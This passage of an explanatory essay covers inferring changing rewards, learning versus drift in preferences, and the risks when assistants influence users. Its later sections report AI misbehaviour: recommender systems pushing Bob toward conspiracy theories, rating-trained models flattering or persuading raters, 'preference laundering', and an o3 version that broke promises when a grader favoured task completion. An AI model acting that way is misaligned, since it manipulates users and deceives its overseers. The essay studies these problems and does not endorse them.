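The reward switches according to a Markov chain, in which the next reward depends only on the present one. The fitting method starts from a guess and calculates how likely each reward was to be active at each step. It then refits each reward to the steps where it was likely, re-estimates the switching probabilities $\Lambda$, and repeats. The rewards are numbered arbitrarily, and researchers add labels such as "thirsty" afterwards.

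When rewards recur, one long log can be enough to recover them (own derivation). Suppose the listener has two moods. In one she plays jazz 90% of the time and in the other 10%, and her mood has a 5% chance of changing each evening. The observer assumes two moods that are mirror images of each other, but does not know these numbers. Let $q$ be the chance of a change and $g$ the distance of each mood's probability from 50%. Choices made $d$ evenings apart then match with probability

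$$0.5 + 2g^2(1-2q)^d.$$

In a long log, the observer finds that choices one evening apart match 78.8% of the time, and choices two evenings apart match 75.9% of the time. These rates give $q = 0.05$ and $g = 0.4$. If she never returned to a mood, the observer could learn nothing about it from later evenings.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the chance of a switch depend on the animal's location, and the reward on the last few places it visited. For example, a mouse that has just drunk and is still near the water is more likely to turn to another goal than one that left the water long ago. On two real animal datasets, their model did better than versions without history dependence. But a reward that depends on history can also represent an agent that learns from that history, as the listener's response to reviews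 showed.

### How quickly to forget

An observer can also follow a changing reward by letting old evidence fade. Krishnamurthy and Yin (2021), in *Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, study agents that are still learning. Each agent starts at a random point and repeatedly moves its parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises its reward $R$. The observer infers these directions from successive values of $\theta$ and uses them to update an estimate $\alpha$ with a constant step size $\mu$. Deliberately added noise keeps $\alpha$ moving, so that in the long run it visits each value in proportion to $e^{cR(\alpha)}$ for some constant $c$. The logarithm of these frequencies therefore gives the reward up to scale and an added constant.

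The 2025 monograph *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* presents a theorem about this method when the reward jumps at rate $\eta$ according to a Markov chain that the observer does not know. The result depends on how $\eta$ compares with $\mu$.

| Speed of the jumps | What the estimate follows |
|---|---|
| Much slower than the observer's updates | In effect, one fixed reward |
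| About as fast | Each reward in turn |
| Much faster | An average of the rewards, weighted by how often each occurs |

The theorem describes the limit of very small steps and gives no error bound for a finite record.

A simpler tracker for the listener shows the trade-off between speed and accuracy in choosing the step size (own derivation). The observer keeps a running estimate of her probability of playing jazz and moves it a fraction $\mu$ of the way towards each new choice. With $\mu = 0.05$, the estimate covers 90% of a change in her taste within 45 evenings, but its random error is about 7 percentage points if she steadily plays jazz 73% of the time. With $\mu = 0.005$, the error falls to about 2 points, but covering 90% of a change takes 460 evenings.

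Krishnamurthy and Yin allow for both learning and a change of reward, which few of these methods do. Their observer can separate the two because it sees the agents' parameters at every step and assumes they follow the gradient. A log of choices, by contrast, contains only the actions such parameters produce.

### Gradual drift and sudden shocks

Cha (2025), in *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks*, considers decision-makers who divide up limited resources, such as a hospital allocating beds. Each decision $x_t$ minimises a cost $c_t(x; \theta_t)$ within the available capacity. The observer knows the form of the cost but not the priorities $\theta_t$. With the whole record available, the observer can choose the path of priorities that minimises

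$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(\theta_t) + \lambda \sum_{t=2}^{T} d(\theta_t, \theta_{t-1}),$$

where $L_t$ measures how far the decision is from being optimal under $\theta_t$, $d$ is a distance, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on change.

Cha gives a condition under which a single decision identifies the priorities, at least among nearby values. The part of the cost gradient at $x_t$ that the capacity limits cannot explain must change whenever the priorities change. If the gradient has the form $A_t\theta + b_t$, and $P_t$ is the projection that removes the part due to the limits, this holds when $P_tA_t$ has full column rank, because every change in $\theta$ then changes $P_tA_t\theta$.

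The condition fails in a simple example (own derivation). Suppose the listener divides six hours a week among jazz, folk and blues, choosing hours $x$ to maximise $\theta \cdot x - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, where $\theta$ is her priorities. She listens for 3, 2 and 1 hours whether her priorities are 3, 2 and 1 or 4, 3 and 2, because her total hours are fixed and only differences between priorities matter. The observer can restore identifiability by assuming that the priorities add up to a known total.

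In Cha's noiseless simulations, the errors were around $10^{-15}$ when the condition held. When he broke it, they averaged 2.37 in a problem modelled on hospitals and 3.24 in one modelled on energy networks. Even when the condition holds, recovery can be unstable, because the error bound divides any mismatch by the smallest singular value of $P_tA_t$. If that value is 0.01, a mismatch of 0.02 allows an error of 2 in the priorities (own calculation). Estimating each period separately can then make steady priorities appear to fluctuate, so Cha links neighbouring periods.

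A second version of the method updates its estimate after each decision. Its performance depends on how far the priorities move in total,

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \|\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}\|.$$

Regret is the extra loss from explaining the decisions with the running estimates. Regret is $O(\sqrt{T})$ compared with the best fixed priorities and $O(\sqrt{T}(1+V_T))$ compared with a moving path. The second bound guarantees that average regret goes to zero only if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ (own derivation). This bound is uninformative if the priorities move by the same amount every period, since $V_T$ then grows in proportion to $T$. Neither bound guarantees that the estimates are close to the true priorities.

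In the hospital problem, raising $V_T$ from 0.92 to 3.66 doubled the average tracking error, from 0.90 to 1.79. After the largest sudden shock, the estimates took about 146 steps to recover. In the energy problem, they had not recovered after 200 steps.

Cha also proves that, under his conditions, if one set of priorities explains every decision, the priorities never changed. An observer who infers drift because no single set fits must assume that every decision was optimal for the true priorities (own derivation). For example, a hospital manager who is still learning which patients benefit most from a bed may appear to have new priorities each month while wanting the same results throughout.

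### Mice in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang, Perona and Meister, 2021), two groups of ten mice moved freely in the dark for seven hours through a maze with 127 nodes. One group was short of water and could find some at the end of one branch. The other group was not short of water, and its maze had none. Each mouse made more than 100 trips from its home at the entrance.

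Ashwood and colleagues fitted their model to the same recordings, and Zhu and colleagues then used the processed version of the data. The study's title describes the mice as learning, but both models explain their behaviour through goals that change.

| | Ashwood and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How goals change | Smoothly | In jumps |
| Reward depends on | Place | Place and action |
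| Goals of the thirsty mice | Water, home | "Thirsty", "tired" |
| Measure of fit | Log-likelihood of held-out trips | The same, plus a criterion that penalises extra parameters |
| Compared with | Random movement and two fixed-reward methods | Random movement and the smooth model |

None of the models in these comparisons learns its way around the maze.

Zhu and colleagues' model predicted held-out trips better than the smooth model did for both groups of mice. They suggest that an animal's goals change in steps rather than smoothly, but the two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that this is why theirs did better. In their simulated grid, their method did better even when both methods used a single fixed reward, which they think is probably because of how it solves for the reward. Their rewards also depend on the action, so each goal in the maze has 508 reward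 values instead of 127 (own calculation). Their model still scored better on the criterion that penalises extra parameters whenever it used more than one goal.

The time scale matters more for the question of learning. Ashwood and colleagues count time in seconds within a trip and apply the same weights to every trip, so their model gives a mouse the same reward 20 seconds into its first trip as 20 seconds into its hundredth. They also used a clustering algorithm to align trips and make them more alike, which left 200 trips from the thirsty group and 207 from the other. Zhu and colleagues likewise start every trip with the same goal probabilities. They find that thirsty mice usually head for the water first and later turn for home.

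If a mouse learns the maze during the night, its late trips should differ from its early ones, and both models average over that difference (own derivation). A mouse can learn the way to the water over many trips and still lose its thirst during each one, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

### When learning looks like drift, and drift like learning

Except for Krishnamurthy and Yin's method, the methods above assume that the agent acts well, or nearly so, under its current reward. The maze models also assume that the mouse knows the maze, so any mistake it makes out of ignorance must show up as a feature of the inferred reward.

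Suppose a mouse wants water equally all night but does not know at first which way to turn at a junction (own derivation). It turns towards the water on 50% of early trips and 95% of later ones. An observer who assumes that the mouse knows the maze throughout calculates a reward difference of $\log(0.5/0.5) = 0$ for the early trips and $\log(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ for the later ones, and wrongly concludes that the mouse became thirsty.

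Another mouse knows the way from the start, does not care about water at first, and becomes thirsty halfway through the night. Its turns have the same frequencies. An observer who uses a learner-based method with a fixed reward concludes that this mouse always wanted water, with a difference of 2.9, and learned where to find it.

The effects of practice, like those of ignorance, can be mistaken for a change in reward. If a mouse begins to follow a familiar route more consistently, the model of Ashwood and colleagues can represent this only as a stronger goal, because it has no separate parameter for how consistently an animal chooses.

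A sudden insight can look like a change of goal (own derivation). When rewards can depend on both place and action, every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability can be explained by some reward, as the formula at the start of this section shows. The $K$ rewards in Zhu and colleagues' model therefore fit the data exactly as well as $K$ policies with no goals attached. One of these policies could describe a mouse before it finds the water, and another could describe it afterwards. Their results are good evidence that mice alternate between a few ways of behaving, but the fit does not show that each one serves a different goal.

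Zhu and colleagues did use a learner as the baseline in a different experiment. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the correct spout changed once a mouse had chosen well for long enough. A model with three recurring rewards predicted the choices better than a model with one. In the model, a situation consists of the last three choices and their outcomes, so there are 64 situations. Under the goal labelled "exploitation", mice chose correctly 86% of the time, mostly by staying with a spout after getting water and switching after getting none. A mouse that always wanted water and was learning where to find it would behave the same way (own derivation). Even if the three-reward model scored higher than the learner, that would not establish that the mice's goals had changed.

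Researchers often use what they know about an experiment to decide how to describe a change in behaviour. In the talk *New methods for tracking and control of dynamic animal behavior during learning*, Pillow, a co-author of the smooth maze model, presents a model that tracks how an animal's behaviour changes from trial to trial. The animals are in training, and he treats the changes as part of learning.

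### A fair test on held-out behaviour

A fair comparison would use the same trips, in their original order, for both models. In the learning model, the mouse's desire for water would stay fixed while its belief about where the water is changed as it explored. In the drift model, thirst could vary over the night as well as within a trip. The observer would fit both models to some of the mice and score their predictions for the others.

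The result of a model comparison can depend on whether the models account for the order of the trips (own derivation). Suppose the mice turn towards the water 50% of the time in the first half of their trips and 95% in the second half. A model that ignores the order predicts 72.5% throughout. A model that predicts 50% and then 95% gains an average of 0.14 in log-likelihood per turn, which over 100 turns amounts to odds of about 1.5 million to 1. A learning model would fit much better than a goal-switching model that treats all trips alike. But a drift model in which thirst rises halfway through the night makes the same predictions as the learning model and gets the same score.

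A comparison can show which events predict the change. If each mouse starts to run straight to the water soon after its first drink, regardless of the time, a learner that updates on that drink will predict better than a model in which thirst rises with time. If direct runs become rare after a long drink and common again some hours later, a model with changing thirst will predict better than a learner with a fixed desire for water. A model that combines learning with changing thirst could predict better than either.

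By the general equivalence, the learner behaves the same as an agent whose reward always equals the learner's estimates, so no score on held-out behaviour can tell them apart. If the mouse starts running directly to the water after its first drink, the observer still has to assume that the drink taught it where the water was, rather than giving it a liking for that branch of the maze.

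## What does the wrong account cost an AI assistant?

For many decisions, the wrong account does no harm. If the listener has moved from jazz to folk, an assistant that picks tonight's music should play folk, whether she discovered a taste she already had or her taste changed. The assistant should act differently under the two accounts when a decision outlasts her present wishes, or when the assistant may have caused the change itself.

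### Plans, requests and regrets

Suppose the streaming service offers two plans for the next six months. The folk plan, which she cannot cancel, gives her a reward of 10 in each month she prefers folk and 2 in each month she prefers jazz. The mixed plan has fewer records of each genre and gives her 8 a month either way. If she was learning and has now finished, she will prefer folk for all six months. If her taste is drifting, suppose she will go back to jazz after two more months. The table gives her total reward (own derivation).

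| Assistant's choice | She was learning | Her taste is drifting |
|---|---|---|
| Folk plan | 60 | 28 |
| Mixed plan | 48 | 48 |

If the assistant mistakes drift for learning, it buys the folk plan and she ends up 20 worse off. If it makes the opposite mistake, it buys the mixed plan and she ends up 12 worse off. If $p$ is the probability that she was learning, the folk plan is better when $60p + 28(1-p) > 48$, which means $p$ must be above 62.5%. The assistant can't estimate $p$ from her log so far, because the log fits both accounts. It can find out which forecast was right from her choices in the third month, but it has to buy a plan before then.

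These forecasts don't follow from the accounts alone. A learner who is still getting evidence may return to jazz, and a taste may change once and then stay the same. But a drifting taste can move in a predictable direction, unlike a Bayesian learner's estimates, so an assistant that knows how tastes usually drift can plan for it.

An assistant may also have to choose between a user's earlier and later requests. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food, then later asks for some. If she has since learned that her diet never caused her health problems, her reward is the same but she knows more about how to satisfy it, and the assistant should follow the new request. If she has come to care less about her health, each request matched her reward when she made it. The assistant then has to decide which reward counts, and learning more about her tastes won't settle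 that. If she made the first request because she expected hunger to cloud her judgement, her reward is fixed, but the earlier request is the better guide to it.

The same applies to undoing a decision (own derivation). Suppose the listener had the assistant delete her folk collection in January. On the learning account, the deletion was a mistake by her own fixed reward, so the assistant should restore the collection and, next time, suggest that she listen before deleting. On the drift account, the deletion suited her in January, so there was no mistake to prevent. Restoring the collection may still be worthwhile, but it may take too much effort to justify if her taste may soon change back.

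### How assistants handle change now

Current language models often miss that a user's preference has changed, so they never reach the choice between the accounts. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, but never mentions the new preference. The model has to pick the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits the old preference. The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time, on questions the researchers had filtered to be hard. All 25 chose the reply that fit the old preference more often than they would have if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

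Two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored 63.5% and 28.5% on a smaller test of 200 questions. They did no better when they saw only the relevant conversations, but adding one sentence that stated the change then raised their scores by 11 and 22 points.

The new chief executive may have learned that direct advice suits her, or her preferences may have changed. The right reply is the same in either case, so the benchmark measures whether a model notices a change, not whether it explains the change correctly. The benchmark's generator makes every change a change in preference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real history can fit several sequences of user states.

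They also measured how often real preferences change. In their study, 160 people rated six preferences before an experience they had planned and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 such experiences, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

Some changes in people's answers are neither learning nor drift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When the same pair of patients came up again, participants changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, and their choices alone did not show why. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been tired, in which case an AI system should ignore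 the change, or may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow their later answers.

An assistant that remembers a preference can also keep applying it without the user noticing. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 scenarios in which a user faces a choice that depends on their values. With neutral stored memories, at most 3% of answers told the user which option to take without explaining the trade-off. Such answers were most common when the researchers planted a preference in memory, and the user could not see why the assistant had made the choice for them. This is especially harmful to someone who is still learning, because the missing trade-off might have changed their mind (own derivation).

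### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues call their model of changing rewards a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. The dynamic version has a reward function $R_\theta$ for each state of mind $\theta$ in a set $\Theta$, and the situation and the state of mind change together with probabilities

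$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Any of the reward functions can be used to score any step, even one where the person is in a different state of mind. If no policy is best under all of them, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown the theories and 10 to being left alone. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone.

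Suppose the system maximises the sum of rewards as Bob feels them at each moment, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t)$. Recommender systems that learn from clicks do roughly this, since each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Over $H$ steps, leaving Bob alone yields $10H$. Always showing him the theories yields −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of $-100 + 100(H-1)$. Over two steps, leaving him alone yields 20 and influencing him yields 0. Over three, leaving him alone yields 30 and influencing him yields 100 (own calculation). By his natural reward function, three steps of influence are worth −300.

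Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for settings with two reward functions and an irreversible change between them. If the changed person can have a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, which pleases users at first and then leaves them disillusioned.

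Even if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, Carroll and colleagues argue that giving it a score far below −100 would not solve the problem. The influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two would outbid each other without end. Adding up their rewards also assumes that one unit means the same to both, which is disputed.

A system could instead judge every step by Bob's initial reward function, $R_{\theta_0}$. If he starts in his natural state, it leaves him alone. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he recovered, it would influence him again against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once he is locked in, he will say he wants more of the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) raises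 a similar concern about systems that hold users to their past preferences while the values around them change.

A learner can also be locked into her first guess (own derivation). If the assistant treats the listener's first guess that she prefers jazz as her true reward and plays only jazz, she may never find out that she would enjoy folk more.

### The same numbers in another story

Carroll and colleagues also tell a story that has the same mathematics but gives a different impression. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge makes her energetic, and she then rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100. She now wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object.

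Many people would welcome the influence in Diana's case, although Carroll and colleagues warn that it may be paternalistic. But her case has the same situations, actions, probabilities and rewards as Bob's, so any rule based only on these must treat the two alike, and if it leads to nudging Diana, it also leads to turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The two accounts explain part of the difference in how the stories strike us (own derivation). We can easily see Diana as a learner who would always have benefited from exercise but underestimates the benefit when she is tired. In that case, −100 is a poor estimate of a fixed reward and 100 is a better one, so the trainer should rely on the second. On the drift account, neither number is an estimate of anything else. The trainer has replaced a wish for rest with a wish for exercise, and has to decide whether it was entitled to make that change.

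Bob's story sounds more like drift, but his reward could also be fixed. Perhaps he has always wanted to know the truth and now wrongly believes that he has found it. In that case, the system has misled him without changing what he wants. So even if an assistant has established that a user's reward is fixed, it still needs to check whether it made the user's beliefs more accurate. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a system that models beliefs separately could judge every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. They add that this, too, is a normative choice.

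### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a system could pursue when rewards change. The table shows what each recommends for Bob, starting in his natural state, and for Derek, whom they adapted from the work of the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. The system can motivate him to become one, but he will then dislike being a poet.

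| Objective | How it judges each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward at that step | Influence | Do nothing |
| Final reward | By the person's reward at the end | Influence | Motivate until the last step |
| Initial reward | By the person's reward at the start | Do nothing | Motivate |
| Natural shifts | By the rewards the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Motivate |
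| Constrained real-time | By the reward at that step, with no change allowed in how rewards evolve | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | By the reward at that step, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Motivate |
| Privileged | By one reward function that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could have | Do nothing | Do nothing |

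Their own proposal, ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability), permits a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function. It then excludes any permitted policy if another permitted policy scores higher under some of those reward functions and lower under none.

Most of the objectives that leave Bob alone seem sensible in his case but not in Diana's, because they also leave her on the sofa. Carroll and colleagues found that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical, and they suspect there is no straightforward solution. They compare the common practice of training language models on human ratings to the final-reward objective. People rate a reply after reading it, so a model can get higher ratings by flattering or persuading them.

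Even a good objective would not remove the commercial motive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts users' preferences to suit its own ends and then appears to serve their wishes.

### Gaining by altering the person

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a related danger in an appendix. Their assistant can leave a person alone, in which case the person follows the best policy for their reward $R$. Or it can choose another reward $R^a$ and make the person follow the best policy for that, $\pi^a$. Armstrong and Mindermann consider three pairs of planner and reward that fit the person's behaviour in both conditions:

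- The person is rational throughout, and wants $R$ if left alone and $R^a$ if altered.
- The person stops being rational when altered, but the behaviour forced on them happens to be what they now want.
- The person wants $R$ throughout, and the assistant has forced them into behaviour that does not serve it.

The drift account fits a rational person whose wants have changed, but not one who wants $R$ throughout, because that person would behave the same way in both conditions.

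Armstrong and Mindermann say an assistant overrides someone's reward when it leads them to behave in ways that have high regret, measured by that reward. On this definition, a manipulative advertisement overrides what people want if it leads them to buy things that serve them badly, while an informative one need not. The assistant can apply this test only if it already knows that $R$ is still the right reward. An assistant that has accepted the drift account would use $R^a$ instead and find no regret.

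Now suppose the assistant thinks that the altered wants are genuine with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Let $V^*_R$ be the most that the person can get by reward $R$, and $V^{\pi^a}_R$ what the altered behaviour is worth by that reward. Leaving the person alone is worth $V^*_R$, and altering them is worth

$$\varepsilon V^*_{R^a} + (1-\varepsilon) V^{\pi^a}_R.$$

Rearranging, altering the person pays when

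$$\varepsilon\,(V^*_{R^a} - V^*_R) > (1-\varepsilon)\,(V^*_R - V^{\pi^a}_R).$$

The left side is the possible gain from giving the person wants that are easier to satisfy, and the right side is the possible loss as measured by the original reward, each multiplied by its probability. The assistant chooses $R^a$, so it can search for one with a large gain and a small loss.

For example, suppose the listener gets a reward of 60 a year if left alone, and the assistant could give her a taste for background music that would be worth 100 a year to her (own derivation). If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, altering her taste is worthwhile as long as she loses less than about 0.4 a year by her original taste. If she loses 10, $\varepsilon$ has to be above 20%. With moderate rewards, a small probability justifies only alterations that hardly interfere with what she wanted before. If the altered reward could be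 enormous, even a tiny probability would justify the alteration, which Armstrong and Mindermann compare to Pascal's wager.

The result is worse for people who make mistakes. Leaving them alone is then worth less than $V^*_R$, but the assistant can get the full $V^*_R$ by choosing $R^a = R$ and making them pursue their own reward perfectly. It gains by doing so even if $\varepsilon$ is zero. A learner makes mistakes before she knows what she likes, so even an assistant that was right about her learning and knew her reward would have a reason to take over her choices (own derivation). Armstrong and Mindermann note that their model does not yet capture self-determination, which most people would say she had lost.

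### Staying uncertain

The assistant could consider both accounts and act according to how probable each one is. Researchers model this with assistance games, in which a person and a machine both aim to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) recommends that an assistant stay uncertain about a user's preferences and condition, and always leave the user a way to correct or stop it.

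Uncertainty helps with the two plans because an assistant that gives the accounts equal probability buys the mixed plan and avoids the larger loss. But if the accounts predict the same choices, the assistant keeps whatever probabilities its designers gave it. The result of Armstrong and Mindermann's calculation also depends on uncertainty.

The available guarantees also exclude cases where the assistant influences the person's preferences. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows those preferences to change from round to round, but only if the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. The paper proves fundamental limits on learning how to assist when the sequence can adapt. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a listener whose taste changes in response to what the assistant plays.

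### Holding back

An assistant could also avoid influencing people unless the influence is clearly good, as ParetoUD requires. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that this rule would often recommend doing nothing, and that AI systems cannot avoid influencing the people who use them. They propose limits on influence instead. Their model represents a person's beliefs and preferences as separate states, so in principle it can distinguish informing someone from changing their preferences. However, the system has to infer both states from behaviour and language, which brings back the original ambiguity.

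One of their limits requires that people not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the preferences they end up with. Bob would pass this test as a contented conspiracy theorist (own derivation), so their other limits are needed too, such as those on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Someone has to set those limits, and a strict one hurts a user who is learning. If the assistant counts every change in the listener's choices as a change in her preferences, it will withhold the review from which she would have learned about folk.

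The assistant can examine its methods as well as their effects. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons a person can evaluate, from manipulation, which often hides its purpose or exploits weaknesses in judgement. An assistant can check the record of its own messages for hidden pressure without knowing which account is true. This would catch many of the worst cases. But if the assistant openly recommends an evening of folk music, that evening may still create a taste as well as reveal one.

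### Asking

The gain from a single added sentence in HorizonBench suggests that assistants should ask users whether their preferences have changed. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asked about the aspects of a task that a person's earlier teaching had left unclear. In simulation, this beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a study with real users, explaining what each question was about improved the results further.

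A user can usually say what she wants now more easily than why it changed. The listener may sincerely say that she always liked folk, but a twin whose taste had drifted might say the same. Asking can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate, and conclude that asking about preferences intervenes in them.

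Assistants could at least keep the reasons that users do give. *TransMem* (2026) describes a memory system that stores ordinary facts about the user along with a record of how one preference replaced another. If Alice had explained why she wanted to avoid fast food, then when she asked for some, her assistant could check whether that reason still applied. It would still need a rule for when the reason applied but she no longer cared.

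## Is there a fact about which account is right?

The listener's behaviour fits both accounts, but one of them may still be true. Something in her head may make her a learner even if nobody can observe it. Alternatively, "learner" may be only a description that observers find useful, or the answer may depend on which of her preferences we mean.

### Looking inside the agent

Two programs can make the same choices in different ways, so reading a program may reveal something that its choices do not. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, so she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. From the cards alone, the chance of that is 1 in 990 (own calculation), but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold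 (give up the hand).

Alice may want to win money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum. In this hand, the two rewards are exact opposites. If she calls to win money, she must have judged Bob's hand from the cards and expected to win, but if she calls to please him, she must have judged it from his confidence and expected to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each case.

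| | Alice wants money | Alice wants to please Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence used | Her cards and the shared cards | Bob's behaviour |
| Rule | Call if the chance of winning is above 50% | Call if the chance of winning is below 50% |

Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can apparently see what each Alice wants.

The same approach could distinguish the listener from her twin (own derivation). Suppose each has a stored number, now 0.6, and plays jazz whenever it is above 0.5. If the number is a belief that jazz is better, it also implies a forecast, such as the earlier 56% chance that the next signal will favour jazz. The listener's program uses the number both to make this forecast and to choose a record, while her twin's uses it only to choose and bases its forecasts on something else. The two can choose and forecast alike for years, but if someone changed the stored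 number directly, only the listener's forecasts would change. This would be a real difference between a belief and a reward, even though it had never appeared in their behaviour.

The main objection is that we have to know what the parts of a program stand for. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that reading Alice's program works only if a variable named "probability of winning" really holds that probability. Suppose the variable in the program on the right actually holds her probability of losing (own derivation). The program then calls when she expects to win, so this Alice wants money after all, the opposite of what we concluded from the label. A brain has no labels, so the observer has to work out what each part represents. Philosophers call this the symbol-grounding problem.

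A brain may not have separate parts for beliefs and rewards either. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and an algorithm learns the categories well enough to use everything people have written about psychology. In the pessimistic one, the brain uses much of the same machinery for all three, as when moral disapproval of impurity draws on the emotion of disgust. A few labelled examples then do not separate the three, and a better algorithm does not help because the categories themselves are not well defined. If one quantity in the listener's brain drives her choices and also affects some of her forecasts, neither account describes her exactly (own derivation).

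Researchers can change an AI system's beliefs by training it, which is much harder to do with a person. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader that scores the model prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with these preferences swapped. The difference between the copies' coding styles shows how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users', and this difference tended to grow over the run. In the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they also used documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things. A late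 version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader wanted the task completed and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they said the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Because every version received the same documents, the trend is unlikely to come from different beliefs about what each party wants. The versions seem to differ instead in how much the grader's wishes count in their choices. This conclusion assumes that the versions absorbed the documents about equally well and that the extra training changed nothing else relevant. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions were better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and found that this did not adequately explain the trend. They did not broadly compare the retrained models with the originals on unrelated tasks. Their measure also does not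 distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The late version could therefore have the same final aim as the early one but have learned that siding with the grader serves it (own derivation).

### Choosing a stance

Armstrong doubts that there is an objective fact about which account is right. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he argues that a preference is an interpretation of an agent, which an observer adopts for some purpose. He starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well for predicting the result of a game against the Go program AlphaZero, but physics is better for predicting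 a planet's path.

Dennett's stance is for predicting behaviour, while Armstrong's "preference stance" is for learning people's preferences in order to satisfy them. An interpretation that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other. Armstrong writes that a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view the AI would not be wrong.

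Armstrong also explains why people's preferences seem so obvious to others. We evolved to understand other people by modelling them on ourselves. Since we all do this in much the same way, we tend to reach the same interpretations and take them for facts about the world. People once applied this ability to the weather and concluded that there were gods. An angry Thor seems a simple explanation of thunder because we can model him on our own minds, but he is much more complex than electromagnetism. Similarly, the listener's friends may agree that she "discovered" folk because that is how they would understand a similar change in themselves.

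A commenter on the essay objected that Armstrong's argument concerns the numbers in a reward function, not what people actually like and dislike. The commenter compared preferences to temperature. A temperature scale can give hotter things higher numbers or lower ones, and neither scale is simpler, but some things really are hotter than others. Likewise, the commenter argued, someone who prefers a happy life to one of pure agony really does prefer it, and anyone who denies this is mistaken.

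The comparison depends on finding something that fixes the direction of a preference (own derivation). Heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, whichever way the scale runs. For preferences, the commenter suggested using how people feel, since people like things in an objective sense. Armstrong replied that a generic outside observer would not attribute any specific preferences to us, and that it is enough for us to have them in a subjective sense, which we can partly define through empathy and reflection. The commenter then asked whether this would still be true of an observer who fully understood conscious experience. If such an observer could tell from a person's experience what they like, preferences would be more than a stance.

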